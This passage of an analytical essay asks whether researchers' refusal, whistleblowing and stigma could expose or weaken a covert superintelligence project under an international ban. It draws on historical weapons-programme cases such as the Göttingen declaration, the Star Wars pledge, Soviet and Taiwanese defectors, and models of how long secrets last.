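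This protest looks like the best case for refusal, because the skill was scarce and the signatories included most of the people who could have led a German bomb project, but it doesn't seem to have stopped one. West Germany had already promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own soil, and Adenauer was asking for American weapons, which required no German physicists. Steve Nadis claimed in Science for the People in 1988 that the protest had completely killed a German bomb project, but he gave no source, and the claim doesn't fit these events.

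The declaration helped start a large protest movement. Adenauer met some of the signatories and repeated that his country would not build its own bomb, but kept the rest of his policy. His party won an absolute majority that September, and in March 1958 parliament approved equipping the army to use nuclear weapons, with the warheads in American custody. His defence ministry also discussed joint nuclear work with France and Italy until Charles de Gaulle ended the talks.

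Adenauer complained that the question had nothing to do with physics, but the eighteen kept their careers. Their promise would probably have been a serious obstacle to a purely German bomb, but much less of one to a government that could get the weapons from an ally. A state that could not hire enough AI researchers might similarly try to steal a trained model or share the work with a friendly country.

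### The Science Council of Japan

Japanese scientists tried to make refusal permanent. In 1950 the Science Council of Japan, the country's main representative body for researchers, declared that scientists would never engage in research for war. It did so out of remorse for their part in the country's war effort. The council issued a similar statement in 1967, after news broke that the American military had helped pay for a physics conference in Japan.

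The council has 210 members, who represent about 840,000 researchers, according to The Japan Times (2017). Nobody asked those researchers to sign anything, so the council's statements can't be counted as individual refusals. The statements have no legal force, but they helped make military research unusual at Japanese universities for half a century. Japan's constitution renounces war and its companies offered plenty of civilian work, so a young scientist could respect the norm while giving up almost nothing.

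The government tested the norm in 2015, when the defence ministry began to fund basic research with possible military uses. The budget rose from ¥300 million in the first year to ¥600 million in the second and ¥11 billion (about $100 million) in the third, The Japan Times reported. In its *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017), the Science Council of Japan affirmed the two earlier statements. It objected that ministry officials, not outside experts, oversaw the projects, and warned that secrecy might follow. The council did not tell researchers to refuse the money, but it asked each university to set up a system to review such proposals and called for more civilian funding.

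The ministry's terms answered many of these objections. According to *Academic Research for Defense* (Nishiyama, 2021), the ministry promised that researchers could publish freely, that it would not classify their results, and that its programme officers would not intervene in the research. A covert project cannot make these promises. Japan's experience therefore suggests that a state can wear down an old taboo by making military money look like any other grant, but not that it could do so in secret.

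Fewer universities applied in the years after the fund opened, but applications later recovered. Companies and government institutes could also apply, so the ministry could spend its budget without the universities that stayed away. The council has also come under pressure. In 2020 the prime minister refused to appoint six of its nominees without giving a reason. In 2022 the council's president wrote that research could no longer be divided neatly into military and civilian, and many people took this to mean that the council was softening its position. A 2025 law provided for turning the council from a state body into a separate corporation.

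A norm that began with remorse for one war has weakened as the people who remember the war have died. If a ban on superintelligence followed a disaster, the stigma against building it might be strong at first and then fade in the same way. Without a disaster, the stigma would be weaker from the start.

### The Star Wars pledge

The largest organised refusal was a response to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. President Reagan had proposed it in 1983 as a shield that would make nuclear missiles useless. In 1985 James Ionson, who ran the programme's office for university research, began energetically recruiting academics. That summer physicists at the University of Illinois and Cornell circulated a pledge not to seek or accept SDI money.

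Physics Today reported that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed by May 1986. They included 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments. The share was higher at Illinois, where 53 of 73 physicists had signed by September 1985, and at Princeton, where 42 of 56 had signed when *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* appeared. Nadis counted more than 7,000 American signatories by early 1988, and over 12,000 worldwide.

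John Kogut, one of the Illinois organisers, refused mainly because he believed SDI would make nuclear war more likely while offering only imaginary protection. In *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, he also cited a poll in which 98% of National Academy of Sciences members in relevant fields thought the shield could not protect the population. Sheldon Glashow, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, told Physics Today that physicists felt the idea insulted their scientific judgement more than their moral sensibilities.

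If Glashow was right, fewer scientists would refuse for moral reasons alone than the pledge suggests. Andy Ruina, a Cornell engineer who took no military money, pointed out that plenty of weapons do work, and he thought that was all the more reason not to build them. AI researchers who sign statements against superintelligence generally think it might work, so they can't dismiss the project as foolish, and some will find it more tempting for that reason.

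Many signatories gave up little. Ionson told the Los Angeles Times (*Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*) that the vast majority worked in fields that had nothing to do with SDI. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but there is some support for his claim. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that a fifth to a quarter of his faculty had shown interest in SDI contracts. Those most likely to take part worked on microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams, which were close to what the programme needed.

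Other scientists gave up income or a career when they refused. David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned from an SDI advisory panel that paid $1,000 a day. Harrison Barrett, a physicist in Arizona, left optical computing after 20 years because the military had become so interested in it. Richard Ruquist had done defence research for 27 years when he gave up a well-paid job with an SDI contractor in 1987. He had decided the year before that the shield would not work, but he stayed because it seemed decades away, a choice he later called "somewhat dishonest". He left when the government announced it would deploy an early version, which he thought made the danger real.

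### Did the pledge slow the programme?

SDI had plenty of applicants despite the pledge. A spokesman said that its university office had received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only 10% of them. Some may have been little more than expressions of interest, but even if two-thirds were worthless, the office would have had more than three serious proposals for every one it could fund.

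Universities were also a small part of the programme. Five states led by California, many of them with established defence industries, won 85% of the major contracts from 1983 to 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Star Wars’ May Harm Economy, Research Group Says*. Employees of companies and weapons laboratories did most of the work, and no professor had come to them with a petition. Cuts elsewhere brought more people into the programme. Barton Lane, a physicist at MIT's fusion centre, observed that people were leaving fusion research for SDI because it had jobs for their skills.

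SDI money could also go to researchers who did not think of their work as missile defence. At Cornell, where the pledge had partly begun, the engineer J. R. Shealy used it to study how to grow semiconductor crystals. According to Charles in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*, Shealy saw the programme as a source of funds, not as a way to shoot down missiles.

The case that the pledge had an effect is stronger in Washington. Scribner reports in *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast* that Congress cut the administration's request for the 1987 budget year by 27%, from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion. Congressional aides told Nadis that the many protests from scientists had encouraged doubts about the programme. One aide thought the boycott was the biggest development in the debate so far, though a lobbyist who opposed SDI said its effect was hard to measure.

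The pledge's effect is hard to separate from that of SDI's other problems. In 1987 the American Physical Society concluded that scientists would need at least ten more years to find out whether laser weapons could work. Members of Congress were also angry that the administration had reinterpreted a missile-defence treaty. SDI still grew, and even its reduced 1987 budget was more than three times what the government had spent on similar research in 1983. The pledge probably contributed to slower growth by influencing votes rather than by depriving laboratories of staff.

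Parnas accepted that his own resignation would not stop SDI, but argued that there would be no programme if everyone who knew the shield could not be trusted refused to take part. He was right, but that would require near-unanimity, and 57% was not enough. The majority still made news, which was what the organisers wanted. *Discursive Choices*, a study of the boycott, treats it as a social movement that challenged how universities and the military did research together.

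The pledge also put pressure on colleagues, as stigma is supposed to do. James Melcher, an MIT engineer who circulated it, said that people at his university avoided talking about SDI as they would something disgusting. Jack Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, shared many of the concerns about the programme but urged extreme caution about pressing other academics to refuse. Some opponents at Cornell wanted to ban SDI research from the campus but dropped the idea, apparently because they feared the precedent. Universities would have less reason to hesitate over banning superintelligence research if it were already illegal.

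If a project were covert, Congress could not cut its budget and newspapers would have no petition against it to report. Public refusal could still help before a ban passes, or while it is under attack, by showing politicians that experts support the ban. Researchers could also promise in advance, as the eighteen West Germans did, not to work on superintelligence for any government. Once a secret project has started, each person offered a job has to decide alone, without knowing how the others answered.

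### The refusals nobody recorded

We can't work out from these cases what share of scientists refuse, because we don't know how many were offered work on secret programmes or how many said no.

Rotblat's case shows how easily a refusal can go unrecorded. We know why he left only because he became a public figure and explained his reasons. If he had kept to the story that the intelligence chief demanded, he would be recorded as having gone home out of worry for his wife. Others may have left with excuses of their own; Hagelstein, for example, told Livermore that he had the flu.

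The American Physical Society's ethics discussion, *Interface with the Public*, notes that scientists who only wanted to refuse SDI money could have done so in silence. An academic who never applies for a grant does not have to tell anyone why, and neither does a student who chooses medical physics because the other jobs are in weapons. Some of these people would be refusing on principle, while others would just prefer medicine.

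Famous scientists are easier to find in the records, and they can refuse more safely. Wiener had a secure professorship, and Kapitsa's reputation may have saved his life. A junior engineer who refused Beria would have been in much greater danger, and historians would probably never have heard of him. The well-known cases therefore tend to understate both how many people refused and how much they suffered for it.

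Other errors inflate the count of refusals, because people like to remember having refused. When the Allies interned ten German atomic scientists in England in 1945, hidden microphones recorded the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker telling the others that Germany had no bomb because its physicists had not wanted one. Otto Hahn answered that he did not believe it, but was thankful they had failed. Without the recording, a historian with only Weizsäcker's account might have counted several more refusals.

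Scientists whom recruiters never approach leave no record of refusing. Suppose recruiters for a secret programme have a list of 500 qualified scientists. They strike off 300 who seem likely to object, approach the other 200, and hire 190. The programme's files show that 5% of those approached refused. If the recruiters judged the 300 correctly, 310 of the 500, or 62%, would have refused. A historian who saw only the records of the 190 hires and ten refusals might conclude that nearly all qualified scientists were willing to do the work.

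The SDI pledge avoids part of this problem because its organisers could compare the signatures with lists of each department's staff. It is the only case here in which we know how many scientists could have refused. But it measures willingness to sign a public statement about a lawful programme that most signatories had never tried to join, so we can't infer from it how the same people would have answered a private offer from a government during a ban.

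A covert employer has good reason to be careful about whom it asks, because anyone who says no remains outside the project and knows that somebody is hiring.

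## Defectors, whistleblowers and the risk of exposure

Stigma can damage a secret programme even if plenty of people are willing to work on it. A scientist who turns down an offer because he thinks the work is wrong may tell somebody about it. An employee who comes to the same opinion after years inside knows much more, so he can do the programme much more harm. Replacing them doesn't remove the risk of exposure, because both still know about the programme.

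### Why insiders talked

The first detailed account of the Soviet germ weapons programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, a biophysicist in Leningrad. In 1974 the defence ministry offered him his own laboratory, with an unlimited budget and permission to hire 400 of the best scientists, supposedly to help Soviet microbiology compete with the West. Wright (2001), in *Vladimir Pasechnik*, reports that Pasechnik realised the laboratory's purpose only after it was running. He grew increasingly distressed and tried repeatedly to switch some of the research to civilian uses. In 1989, 16 years after the founding of Biopreparat, the programme's civilian front, he defected to Britain while attending a conference.

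Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's second-in-command, left in 1992 for different reasons. By his own account, he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991 and saw that the secret programme he had heard about for years did not exist. He resigned, came to fear the security service, and moved his family to the United States. He gave up less than Pasechnik had, because the Soviet Union had already collapsed. By 1998 Alibek was a programme manager at Battelle, an American research contractor.

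Colonel Chang Hsien-yi was deputy director of the institute that did Taiwan's nuclear weapons research. He was also a CIA informant, and in January 1988 the Americans smuggled him out of the country. When his memoir came out, he said he had feared that "ambitious politicians might use nuclear weapons" (Taipei Times, 2017). Cheung, who interviewed him for CNN, writes that Chang still believes he made the right decision.

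Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at Dimona, the centre of Israel's nuclear weapons programme. He lost his job there in 1985 and left with photographs he had secretly taken inside. London's *Sunday Times* published his account in October 1986. He said the public had a right to know.

Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist, worked for more than 25 years at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet nerve agents. His duties included checking that no traces escaped for foreign spies to find. In newspaper articles in 1991 and 1992, he revealed that Moscow had developed new nerve agents while negotiating a treaty to ban chemical weapons, and said he spoke out because of this hypocrisy. The institute sacked him after the first article, so he also had a grievance by the time he wrote the second. The authorities arrested him in October 1992 but dropped the case in 1994.

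Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programmes and seems to have had no moral objection to them. In August 1995 he fled to Jordan after a feud with Saddam's son Uday, apparently hoping to replace Saddam. He found little support, returned to Iraq the next February on a promise of pardon, and died in a gun battle with his relatives within days.

All of them except Kamel gave reasons that were at least partly moral, but they also had reputations to protect. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found a similar mixture of motives in a random sample of well-known whistleblowers, mostly from companies and government agencies. At least 87% had a moral motive, at least a third had a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. Only two of the 30 clearly acted for moral reasons alone. Beri and Baker compared the whistleblowers'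 own explanations with other people's accounts, but they could sample only famous cases in which the information got out, so their percentages can't show how many insiders with the same motives kept quiet.

It is hard to say how much the stigma against these weapons contributed to the disclosures. Mirzayanov's complaint depended on it, since he was objecting to hypocrisy and there would have been none without a proposed ban. Pasechnik said that for a long time he did not know his work violated a treaty, and learning this may have added to his distress. Chang worried about what politicians would do with a bomb, and Kamel worried about his own position. A ban probably contributed to some of these disclosures, but fear and family quarrels can also expose a programme.

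### What the disclosures changed

| Insider | Programme | Disclosure | Approximate years of secret work before | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanunu | Israeli nuclear | 1986 | 28 | The programme continued |
| Chang | Taiwanese nuclear | 1988 | 20 | It stopped within months |
| Pasechnik | Soviet biological | 1989 | 16 | It continued for at least two years |
| Alibek | Soviet biological | 1992 | 19 | Russia had already officially banned the work |
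| Mirzayanov | Soviet and Russian chemical | 1991–92 | 20 | Russia did not declare the new agents |
| Kamel | Iraqi, especially biological | 1995 | 10 | Iraq admitted much more about past work |

Only Taiwan's programme stopped promptly because an insider, Chang, talked. American officials had suspected the programme for years. The Taipei Times (1999) recounts that the CIA concluded in 1974 that Taiwan was running its nuclear programme "with a weapon option clearly in mind", and that Taiwan's premier promised two years later not to reprocess nuclear fuel. Chang's information was specific enough for Washington to confront an ally that depended on American protection. Taiwan stopped building a secret plant that could have produced plutonium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988), and shut down a research reactor. The BBC's *The man who helped prevent a nuclear crisis* reports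 a belief that Taiwan was a year or two from a bomb.

Many people in Taiwan think Chang Hsien-yi did wrong. In another Taipei Times (2017) article, Chang Jung-feng, who served on a later president's national security team, called the defection a betrayal that had deprived the country of a deterrent. The physicist Ta-you Wu objected through official channels and persuaded President Chiang Kai-shek to drop a 1967 plan to produce plutonium, but some in the military later called him a traitor too, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*.

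The Soviet government was much harder to pressure. Pasechnik's disclosures led American and British leaders to challenge Mikhail Gorbachev, and foreign inspectors visited Biopreparat sites in 1991. Alibek told Congress that the programme still existed then and that officials covered up the evidence as best they could. President Boris Yeltsin banned the work in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1998, Alibek still doubted that Russia had dismantled the whole programme, partly because no inspector had ever entered the military laboratories.

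A defector is also limited to exposing what he has seen. Zilinskas explains that even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to learn about the highest-level decisions.

Vanunu's photographs caused a sensation, but the United States had known or suspected since the 1960s that Israel was building nuclear weapons and had decided to tolerate it. Russia signed the ban on chemical weapons in 1993 without declaring the agents that Mirzayanov had revealed, and in 2018 attackers used one of those agents against a former Russian spy in England. Iraq had ended most of its weapons work in 1991, but weeks before Kamel fled it was still denying that it had ever put germs into weapons. After he left, it admitted that it had and gave inspectors hundreds of thousands of pages of documents, which it claimed he had hidden.

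Exposure stopped a programme quickly only when a foreign government was able and willing to end it. Under the draft treaty for a conditional ban, a coalition led by the United States and China would probably have the power to end a small country's programme, but it would have much less power over the United States or China.

### When people who refuse an offer report it

If a project needs n people, and a fraction a of those it approaches accept, n(1 − a)/a people will refuse. For the hypothetical project that needs 150 people, that means 150 refusals if half of those it approaches accept. If a ban cuts acceptance to 5%, the project has to approach 3,000 people, and 2,850 will refuse. If 1% of those who refuse tell the authorities, we should expect 1.5 reports in the first case and 28.5 in the second.

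Nobody knows what share of the people involved would report the project. The table shows how likely the authorities are to receive at least one report at different reporting rates, assuming people decide independently.

| Share of refusers who report | Chance of a report at 50% acceptance | Chance of a report at 5% acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 94% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 25% |

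Stigma makes the biggest difference in the middle row, where reporting is rare but not extremely rare. If 1% report, even a project that half of researchers would join probably won't stay secret. A ban might also raise the reporting rate, because someone who thinks the work is criminal has more reason to call the police than someone who merely doesn't want the job.

Still, scientists who refuse to join a secret weapons project may not report it. Lise Meitner and Franco Rasetti both refused to work on the atomic bomb, and neither is known to have told an outsider about the project. They had little reason to, since the project was lawful and was meant to help defeat Hitler. Researchers who refused to join a banned project in peacetime would owe it less loyalty, but they might stay silent because they feared the government behind it or doubted that the offer was real.

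A real recruiter would not approach 3,000 people, because that would be 60% of the 5,000 qualified researchers in the earlier example, and the whole field would soon hear about it.

### How long insiders keep a secret

The project must also keep the people it hires from talking. Suppose 150 people know its purpose and work on it for three years, and each has a 1% chance of leaking in any year. Over those 450 person-years, the chance that at least one of them leaks is 1 − 0.99^450, or 98.9%.

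One per cent is only an illustration, and the Soviet experience suggests a much lower rate. If 5,000 informed insiders worked in the germ weapons programme for 15 years before Pasechnik defected, that would be one defection in 75,000 person-years. At that rate, a project of 150 people would have a 0.6% chance of exposure over three years.

The estimate depends heavily on the number of insiders. The clearance rate at Vector, the Siberian virus institute, implies only about 430 official insiders in the whole Soviet programme. Using that figure instead of 5,000 raises the chance to about 7%. One defection is also too few to establish a rate, and the true rate could easily have been several times higher. The Soviet Union was a police state that controlled who could travel abroad, so a project in a freer country would probably leak more.

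Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate a general rate. He wanted to know whether a huge conspiracy, such as a faked moon landing, could stay secret. His model gives the chance of exposure within t years as

L = 1 − e^(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

where N is the number of people who know and p is the chance that any one of them leaks in a given year. He estimated p from three American scandals that insiders exposed: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated, and bad forensic science at the FBI. For each, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time the secret came out.

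His lowest estimate of p was about 4 in a million, and his highest was 245 in a million. For 150 people over three years, these give a chance of exposure of about 0.2% to 10%. That is close to the range from the Soviet figures and far below 98.9%.

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because Grimes had to guess how many people knew each secret. For PRISM he used 30,000, the NSA's entire staff. Robbins (2017) objects in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that the true number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If it was 300, the same method gives our project a 16% chance of exposure. Grimes deliberately chose high numbers to avoid exaggerating how often people leak. That was sensible for testing theories about the moon landing, but it means his results may understate a covert project's risk of exposure.

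Robbins also points out that the data leave out secrets that never came out, which would bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Grimes accepts that it might but thinks his cautious choices outweigh this bias. Hagen (2022) concludes in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that the common belief that conspiracies tend to fail still has little support. Better data on exposed secrets would not settle this, because nobody can count the secrets that people have kept.

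The model also had a mathematical error. For groups whose members die or leave, some of Grimes's curves showed the chance that the secret had already been exposed falling over time, which is impossible. nmrqip (2016) pointed this out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, posted on the journal's website within days of publication, and Grimes issued a correction that left his results for groups of constant size unchanged. The formula still uses the chance of at least one leak in a year as if it were the average number of leaks, so that average can never exceed one a year, however many people know the secret. This hardly matters when p is tiny, but at a yearly rate of 1%, the formula gives 90% where the simpler calculation gives 98.9%.

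A more serious problem for any such calculation is that people do not leak at a constant rate. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, describes the process as "memoryless", meaning that what has already happened does not affect the chance of a leak. But Pasechnik's distress grew over years, and many Soviet scientists talked once the state that threatened them had gone. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses a more useful idea from the philosopher Charles Pigden, who calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members lose little and gain much by leaving. Governments can change both what defectors lose and what they gain, so the leak rate depends partly on policy.

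### How employers lower the risk

The easiest way to avoid reports from people who refuse is to approach only those who are likely to accept. If careful screening raises acceptance to 95%, the project can hire 150 people with about eight refusals. If 1% of refusers report the project, the chance of any report is then only about 8%, whereas at 5% acceptance a report is nearly certain. Good screening could therefore cancel most of the advantage that stigma gives the authorities.

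Recruiters can also tell candidates very little until they commit. Alibek's recruiter mentioned only biological defence, so if Alibek had refused and gone to a foreign embassy, he would have had almost nothing to report.

Cover stories reduce the number of insiders who could reveal a programme's purpose, but they also bring in people who would have refused an honest offer. Pasechnik apparently thought he was founding a civilian laboratory, and became his programme's most damaging employee. People who knowingly join a stigmatised project are less likely to feel guilty about it later, but some will have joined mainly for the money, and a bigger payment might persuade them to talk.

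A government can make it hard for insiders to leave or to contact anyone abroad. Pasechnik escaped only because he was allowed to attend a foreign conference. A government can also frighten those who remain by punishing anyone who talks. Israeli agents lured Vanunu from London to Rome, drugged him and shipped him home. His story still appeared days later, but he spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement.

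Controls like these would make recruiting more expensive for an AI project and could also reveal the project's existence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. If dozens of well-known AI researchers stopped publishing and attending conferences, their colleagues would notice.

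A simpler precaution is to hire fewer people, which *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists as one way to evade whistleblowers. If each staff member had a 1% chance of leaking each year, cutting the staff from 150 to 15 would reduce the chance of exposure over three years from 98.9% to 36%.

### Rewards and protection for AI researchers

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to detect covert AI projects. He proposes secure, anonymous reporting channels and strong incentives to use them. He models the incentives on a programme run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets in the US. The programme gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. In one case,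 three people received $83 million for revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused its customers' money.

Rewarding whistleblowers with a share of the penalty would work well against a company but badly against a government, which might never pay a fine. For a government project, the coalition would have to offer a fixed reward from its own funds. It could afford a large one, since it would be paying only a few people, while the covert project has to pay everyone it employs. A $100 million reward would cost less than giving 150 researchers an extra $1 million each for one year.

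The evidence that rewards lead people to report wrongdoing is reasonable but not conclusive. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample used a legal process that could have paid them, so most of the sample provides little evidence about rewards. Beri and Baker also cite a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report wrongdoing, though the results conflict on whether payment weakens people's moral reasons for reporting.

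Protection may matter as much as money. At least 57% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and at least 43% damaged their careers. Insiders in a secret state project and their relatives would risk far more. Scher therefore suggests guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers' families. The draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would also have countries provide safe-conduct travel documents and arrange secure transit. Mistreating a whistleblower or revealing a protected identity would itself violate the treaty. But a second violation would probably not deter a government already hiding a superintelligence project.

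It might also block or alter an employee's messages. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests letting employees report in person at a building that the other side's inspectors have secured. According to the report, even rewards and asylum would probably not overcome a determined effort to compartmentalise the work and keep employees loyal. Mauricio Baker, its lead author, also worked on the study of 30 whistleblowers.

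Inspectors could also interview researchers. Under Scher's plan, they would ask people with relevant skills whether they had done prohibited work since the ban began or been offered any. Someone who has refused a secret offer can normally just keep quiet about it, but in an interview he would have to lie. If a project had approached 3,000 people, inspectors who interviewed a random tenth of the field would meet about 300 of them.

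Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. But if that country runs the covert project, the researcher would not want its observer in the room. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) instead recommends neutral locations and guarantees of safety. In November 2002, the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to take scientists and their families abroad for interviews without Iraqi observers. The inspectors had held no interviews abroad when the United States invaded four months later.

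Scher's most aggressive proposal is for the authorities to make false recruitment offers and catch researchers who accept them. If such offers were common, researchers could not be sure that a real one was genuine. Accepting an offer would become riskier, and reporting it would be the safest way to avoid suspicion. This could raise the reporting rate well above 1%. False offers would work best against companies, cartels and foreign recruiters, because a government running its own project could stop other countries from making them on its territory, or assure its recruits that no one would prosecute them. A recruiter whose target refused could also claim that the offer had only been a test.

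### Getting a tip believed

Even a true report is useless if nobody believes it. Western officials knew little about Pasechnik and at first treated his information with caution. Alibek, who had been senior to him, did not confirm it until three years after Pasechnik defected.

An office that offers large rewards would also have to find the true reports among many useless ones. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to only 47 people. Critics quoted by Beri and Baker say that the 30 to 50 employees who sort the tips are far too few. At least 40% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample doubted that anyone would act on their information, so an office known for ignoring tips would soon receive fewer good ones.

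Asylum can attract false reports as well. An Iraqi code-named Curveball, who sought asylum in Germany in 1999, claimed that Iraq had mobile germ weapons laboratories. The United States presented his story to the Security Council in February 2003 as part of its case for war, and he later admitted that he had invented it. Kamel had also told inspectors that Iraq destroyed its banned weapons after the 1991 war, a claim that turned out to be largely correct. American and British leaders rarely mentioned this claim, though they cited his defection as evidence of how much Iraq had hidden.

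Stigma would help expose the project because more candidates would refuse, and several people who independently describe the same offer are more convincing than one. Suppose the authorities act only after three reports. If 1% of refusers report, the chance of at least three reports is about 19% when half of the candidates accept, and nearly 100% when only 5% do. Screening would reduce this advantage too, since eight refusals would almost never lead to three reports.

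Investigators could check some tips about an AI project by looking for the chips and electricity it needed. That might require access to a site that the host government did not want them to see. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, which can't refuse. According to Scher, no country has ever demanded one.

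## Whether stigma lowered the quality of staff and results

A covert project that finds willing staff and stays hidden can still fail if its staff aren't good enough, or if good staff do poor work. Most secret nuclear projects since 1970 have been slow or have failed, and the largest biological programmes achieved less than one would expect from their budgets. Advocates of a ban might hope that stigma was partly responsible.

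### What a smaller pool does to quality

The earlier example treated all 5,000 researchers as equally able. Suppose instead that their ability varies and is unrelated to how much they mind the work. Strong stigma would reduce the number who accept the project's offer from 1,000 to 250. The table shows where the average recruit would rank in the whole field, with 100 as the best.

| Staff hired | Best of 1,000 willing | Best of 250 willing | Chosen without regard to ability |
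|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 92.5 | 70 | 50 |
| 20 | 99 | 96 | 50 |

Stigma does a lot of damage to a team of 150 and hardly any to a team of 20. But an employer that chose people for loyalty rather than ability would do worse than either team, even if nobody minded the work.

Stigma would do more harm than this if the ablest researchers were also the most reluctant, and less if some of them were enthusiasts. The first is plausible because the ablest have the best alternatives and the most reputation to lose. Nobody seems to have measured how ability and reluctance were related in any weapons programme. The Star Wars pledge came closest to a test, but no one compared the research the programme funded with what the physicists who signed might have produced for it.

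### Hymans on interference

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans tries to explain why nuclear weapons seem to have become harder to build. All seven states that started serious projects between the 1940s and the 1960s succeeded, taking seven years on average. Ten more have tried since 1970, but only three had succeeded when he wrote, taking 17 years on average. These figures come from *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), in which three reviewers debate the book with Hymans.

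His explanation is that scientists work well when their employer respects them as professionals. It has to give them ample resources, let them control how they work, and win their commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. A ruler who manages them arbitrarily or for political ends destroys their motivation, and money and threats are poor substitutes for it. Hymans thinks such mismanagement is most likely in what he calls neo-patrimonial states, where personal power counts for more than rules. In The Diplomat (2012), he argued that most attempts since about 1970 have been in such states and have often failed despite getting around international controls.

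His main cases are Iraq, China, Yugoslavia and Argentina, and of these only China succeeded. General Nie Rongzhen protected the Chinese scientists from Mao's interference, and they tested a device after about five years, according to a 2013 review from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Tito ordered a Yugoslav bomb in 1974, but much of the country's scientific talent had emigrated. Argentina under Juan Perón paid for a project that turned out to be a scientific fraud.

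Gaurav Kampani, one of the reviewers, concludes from these cases that political leaders can't judge their own experts. Other scientists normally check the work, but a clandestine programme escapes most of those checks. Any secret project could therefore hire the wrong people from a good pool of candidates, and its leaders might not find out for years.

Another reviewer, Matthew Fuhrmann, points out that Stalin's Soviet Union was as neo-patrimonial as any state, yet ran the second most efficient nuclear project in history. The United States, which ran the most efficient one, scores lower than Britain, France, Israel and South Africa on the index of government capacity that Hymans uses. Hymans replies that institutions do not fully determine results and that the index is very crude. His case studies relied on many qualitative signs and on the opinions of country specialists, a method he admits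 is hard to replicate. Knowing that a project failed also makes it easier to see bad management in it.

Stigma may have lowered the average quality of nuclear projects by deterring competent governments, even if it deterred no scientists. Neither Hymans nor his reviewers discuss this possibility. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, just when the projects' performance began to fall. Well-run states such as Sweden and West Germany, which could probably have built a bomb quickly, joined the treaty and did not try. Disapproval of nuclear weapons may have been part of their reason, but pressure from allies may explain their choice just as well.

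### Iraq's slow nuclear project

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969, so its weapons project was prohibited from the start. Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist whom the government had detained, led the project after his detention, but it had produced no bomb by 1991. Hymans mostly blames political control, especially after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over the project in 1987.

Kampani thinks the dates don't fit the claim that the regime's way of governing ruined scientific work. Saddam largely left the scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, and they still made little progress. Kampani blames Jafar, who insisted on his own technical approach over a proven one and discouraged his staff from discussing their work with each other. Iraq was also short of technical workers and had weak industry. Kampani asks why, if the regime's way of governing was the problem, it succeeded with missiles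 and chemical weapons. The most likely answer is that those projects placed less demand on Iraq's small technical workforce.

Fear made the problems worse. In her book on Iraq and Libya, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer says that frightened scientists and officials gave their rulers unrealistic estimates of progress (summarised in Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*). Iraq lost at least one senior scientist, Hussain al-Shahristani, because he refused to help. But none of these scholars blames the project's failure on scientists' disapproval of the bomb.

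### Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on skill and secrecy

The same roundtable discusses *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who spent two years doing fieldwork on the Soviet programme in Kazakhstan and interviewed former weapons scientists from both superpowers. She compares the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African biological programmes with Aum Shinrikyo's. She had already argued in a 2012 article, also titled *Barriers to bioweapons*, that collecting the right information and experts does not guarantee success.

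Weapons programs that struggle often lack tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and by working with others, and that documents don't convey. This knowledge is lost when a team breaks up. In the early 2000s the American government tried to reproduce a foam used in Trident missile warheads, but many of the specialists had retired, and the work ran into problems and rising costs. The United States and the Soviet Union also had long delays and repeated failures when they moved biological weapons work from one site or team to another.

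Tacit knowledge makes mid-level staff more valuable than they look. In the early 1990s, officials in Washington commonly worried about some 500 former Soviet weapons scientists, because they thought only those people could lead a foreign programme. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, put the number who mattered at about 60,000. He argued that most countries that wanted such weapons already had leaders but lacked specialists, engineers and technicians with years of practical experience.

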